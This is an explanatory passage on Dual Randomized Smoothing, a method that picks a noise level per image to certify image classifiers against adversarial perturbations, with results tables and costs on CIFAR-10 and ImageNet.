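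To guarantee a constant σ without a memory, Sun, Mao and Vechev smooth the choice of σ itself. A second network, the estimator, classifies an image by noise level instead of by content. On CIFAR-10 the options are 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. Certification has two stages:

1. Add noise with a fixed standard deviation of 1.0 to many copies of the image, run the estimator on each, and take the σ with the most votes. The usual formula gives R_σ, the distance within which this choice cannot change.
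2. Add noise at the chosen σ to new copies, run the classifier on each, and compute R_c in the usual way.

For example, if the estimator chooses σ = 0.5 with R_σ = 0.6, and the classifier's p_A is 0.95, then R_c is 0.82 and the final radius is 0.6, the smaller of the two. Each stage gets half of the allowed failure probability, which barely reduces the radius. At σ = 1 and p_A = 0.99, the radius falls from 2.290 to 2.288.

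### Training the estimator and the classifier

The estimator needs labels giving the best σ for each training image. The training program certifies every image at each candidate σ, using only 100 noisy copies, and drops images that get no certificate at any level. Increasing the number of copies to 1,000 or 10,000 hardly changed the results.

A wrong choice of σ matters more for some images than for others. If an image has radii of 0, 1.6 and 0 at the three noise levels, only the middle level is useful. If the radii are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, the choice makes little difference. The labels therefore weight each σ in proportion to the exponential of its radius, which gives weights of 0.14, 0.71 and 0.14 for the first image and 0.32, 0.36 and 0.32 for the second. Compared with labels that name only the best σ, these labels made the estimator pick the best σ less often, but it also made fewer mistakes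 that greatly reduced the radius.

The estimator must also give the same answer throughout a large ball, or R_σ will limit the final radius. Sun, Mao and Vechev added the consistency regularization loss of Jeong and Shin, giving more weight to images with a large classification radius. This enlarged R_σ and raised certified accuracy at large radii, but made the choice of σ less accurate and slightly lowered certified accuracy at small radii.

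The two networks depend on each other, so training alternates between them. The program first trains the estimator for an existing classifier, then fine-tunes the classifier on images with noise at the estimated levels. On CIFAR-10, it then computes new labels and trains a second estimator for the improved classifier. Further rounds might help slightly but would take much more computation. Sun, Mao and Vechev stopped after one round on ImageNet.

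### Results and what they compare

*Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* by Jeong and Shin, here called Multiscale, is the main earlier method in the comparison. It tries noise levels from largest to smallest and uses the first that gives a certificate. That level is often too high, since an image may barely get a certificate at σ = 1 but have a much larger certified radius at σ = 0.5.

The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent, with 10,000 noisy copies per stage. All rows use a diffusion denoiser.

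| Method | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.25 | 86.6 | 73.9 | 57.0 | 35.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 73.5 | 62.2 | 49.5 | 38.2 | 28.6 | 19.5 | 11.2 | 0 |
| Fixed σ = 1.0 | 48.0 | 39.9 | 32.2 | 25.2 | 19.3 | 14.5 | 10.3 | 4.9 |
| Dual RS, classifier unchanged | 68.3 | 55.3 | 41.3 | 29.0 | 19.9 | 12.7 | 7.6 | 3.5 |
| Multiscale, fine-tuned | 76.5 | 54.8 | 39.2 | 28.5 | 21.3 | 16.0 | 11.4 | 5.3 |
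| Dual RS, fine-tuned | 70.5 | 57.5 | 45.3 | 34.2 | 24.7 | 17.8 | 12.5 | 6.7 |

Fine-tuned Dual RS beats Multiscale at every radius above 0, but its clean accuracy is six percentage points lower. At radii 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0, the relative gains are 15.6%, 20.0% and 15.7%, or about three to six percentage points.

Dual RS does less well against a fixed noise level. With σ = 0.5 and no fine-tuning, the ordinary classifier certifies more images than fine-tuned Dual RS at every radius up to 1.25. Dual RS is ahead only from radius 1.5, which is close to the largest radius that σ = 0.5 can certify with 10,000 copies. Fine-tuned Dual RS beats σ = 1 at every radius, but part of this lead comes from fine-tuning, since Dual RS without it falls behind σ = 1 from radius 1.25 on. The table has no fixed-noise classifier with similar fine-tuning.

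The estimator causes the shortfall. If it always chose the σ with the largest correct radius, and R_σ never limited the result, Dual RS would match or beat the best fixed σ at every radius. With the unchanged classifier, Dual RS certifies 41.3% at radius 0.5, compared with 57.0% for a fixed σ of 0.25. Estimating how much noise an image tolerates is hard because the estimator only sees copies that already carry noise of σ = 1.

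The pattern on ImageNet is similar, with σ = 0.5 and σ = 1 as the options:

| Method | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0 |
| Fixed σ = 1.0 | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
| Multiscale, fine-tuned | 75.0 | 55.8 | 41.0 | 30.8 | 25.2 |
| Dual RS, fine-tuned | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

Dual RS achieves relative improvements over Multiscale of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, but certifies a third fewer images at radius 2.0. At every radius in the table, one or the other of the two fixed noise levels beats Dual RS. Its advantage is that a single classifier keeps 74% clean accuracy and still certifies some images at radius 2.0, while neither fixed level can do both.

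### Costs and practical choices

Dual RS took 22.6 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image on an NVIDIA RTX 4090 GPU, about 60% longer than the 14.1 seconds for standard smoothing. Multiscale took 20.2 seconds on average, but up to 42 seconds for images that needed all three noise levels.

Training took 19.5 hours on one card for CIFAR-10, including both estimators. On ImageNet it took 115.8 hours, and computing the labels occupied 128 cards for 42.2 of those hours. The whole ImageNet run used about 5,900 card-hours, even though it started from a pre-trained denoiser and classifier. Tests on CIFAR-10 suggest that training could use less compute, since an estimator trained on 20% of the images worked almost as well, and so did one with 20 layers instead of 110.

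The theorem also allows a different classifier at each σ, so the estimator can choose between existing networks. Sun, Mao and Vechev paired a denoising classifier fine-tuned at σ = 0.25 with a network trained for large radii at σ = 1. The pair gave a better trade-off than one unchanged classifier used at both levels.

More noise levels do not necessarily help. Adding 0.75 to the three CIFAR-10 options lowered certified accuracy at every radius, probably because the estimator had more wrong levels to choose from. With only 0.25 and 0.5, and with the estimator's own noise reduced to 0.5, an unchanged classifier reached 78.4% clean accuracy, five points more than with a fixed σ of 0.5, but its certified accuracy was one to three points lower at radii from 0.5 to 1.25. For a user who doesn't need radii above about 1.5, Dual RS works better with these two levels than with the full range.
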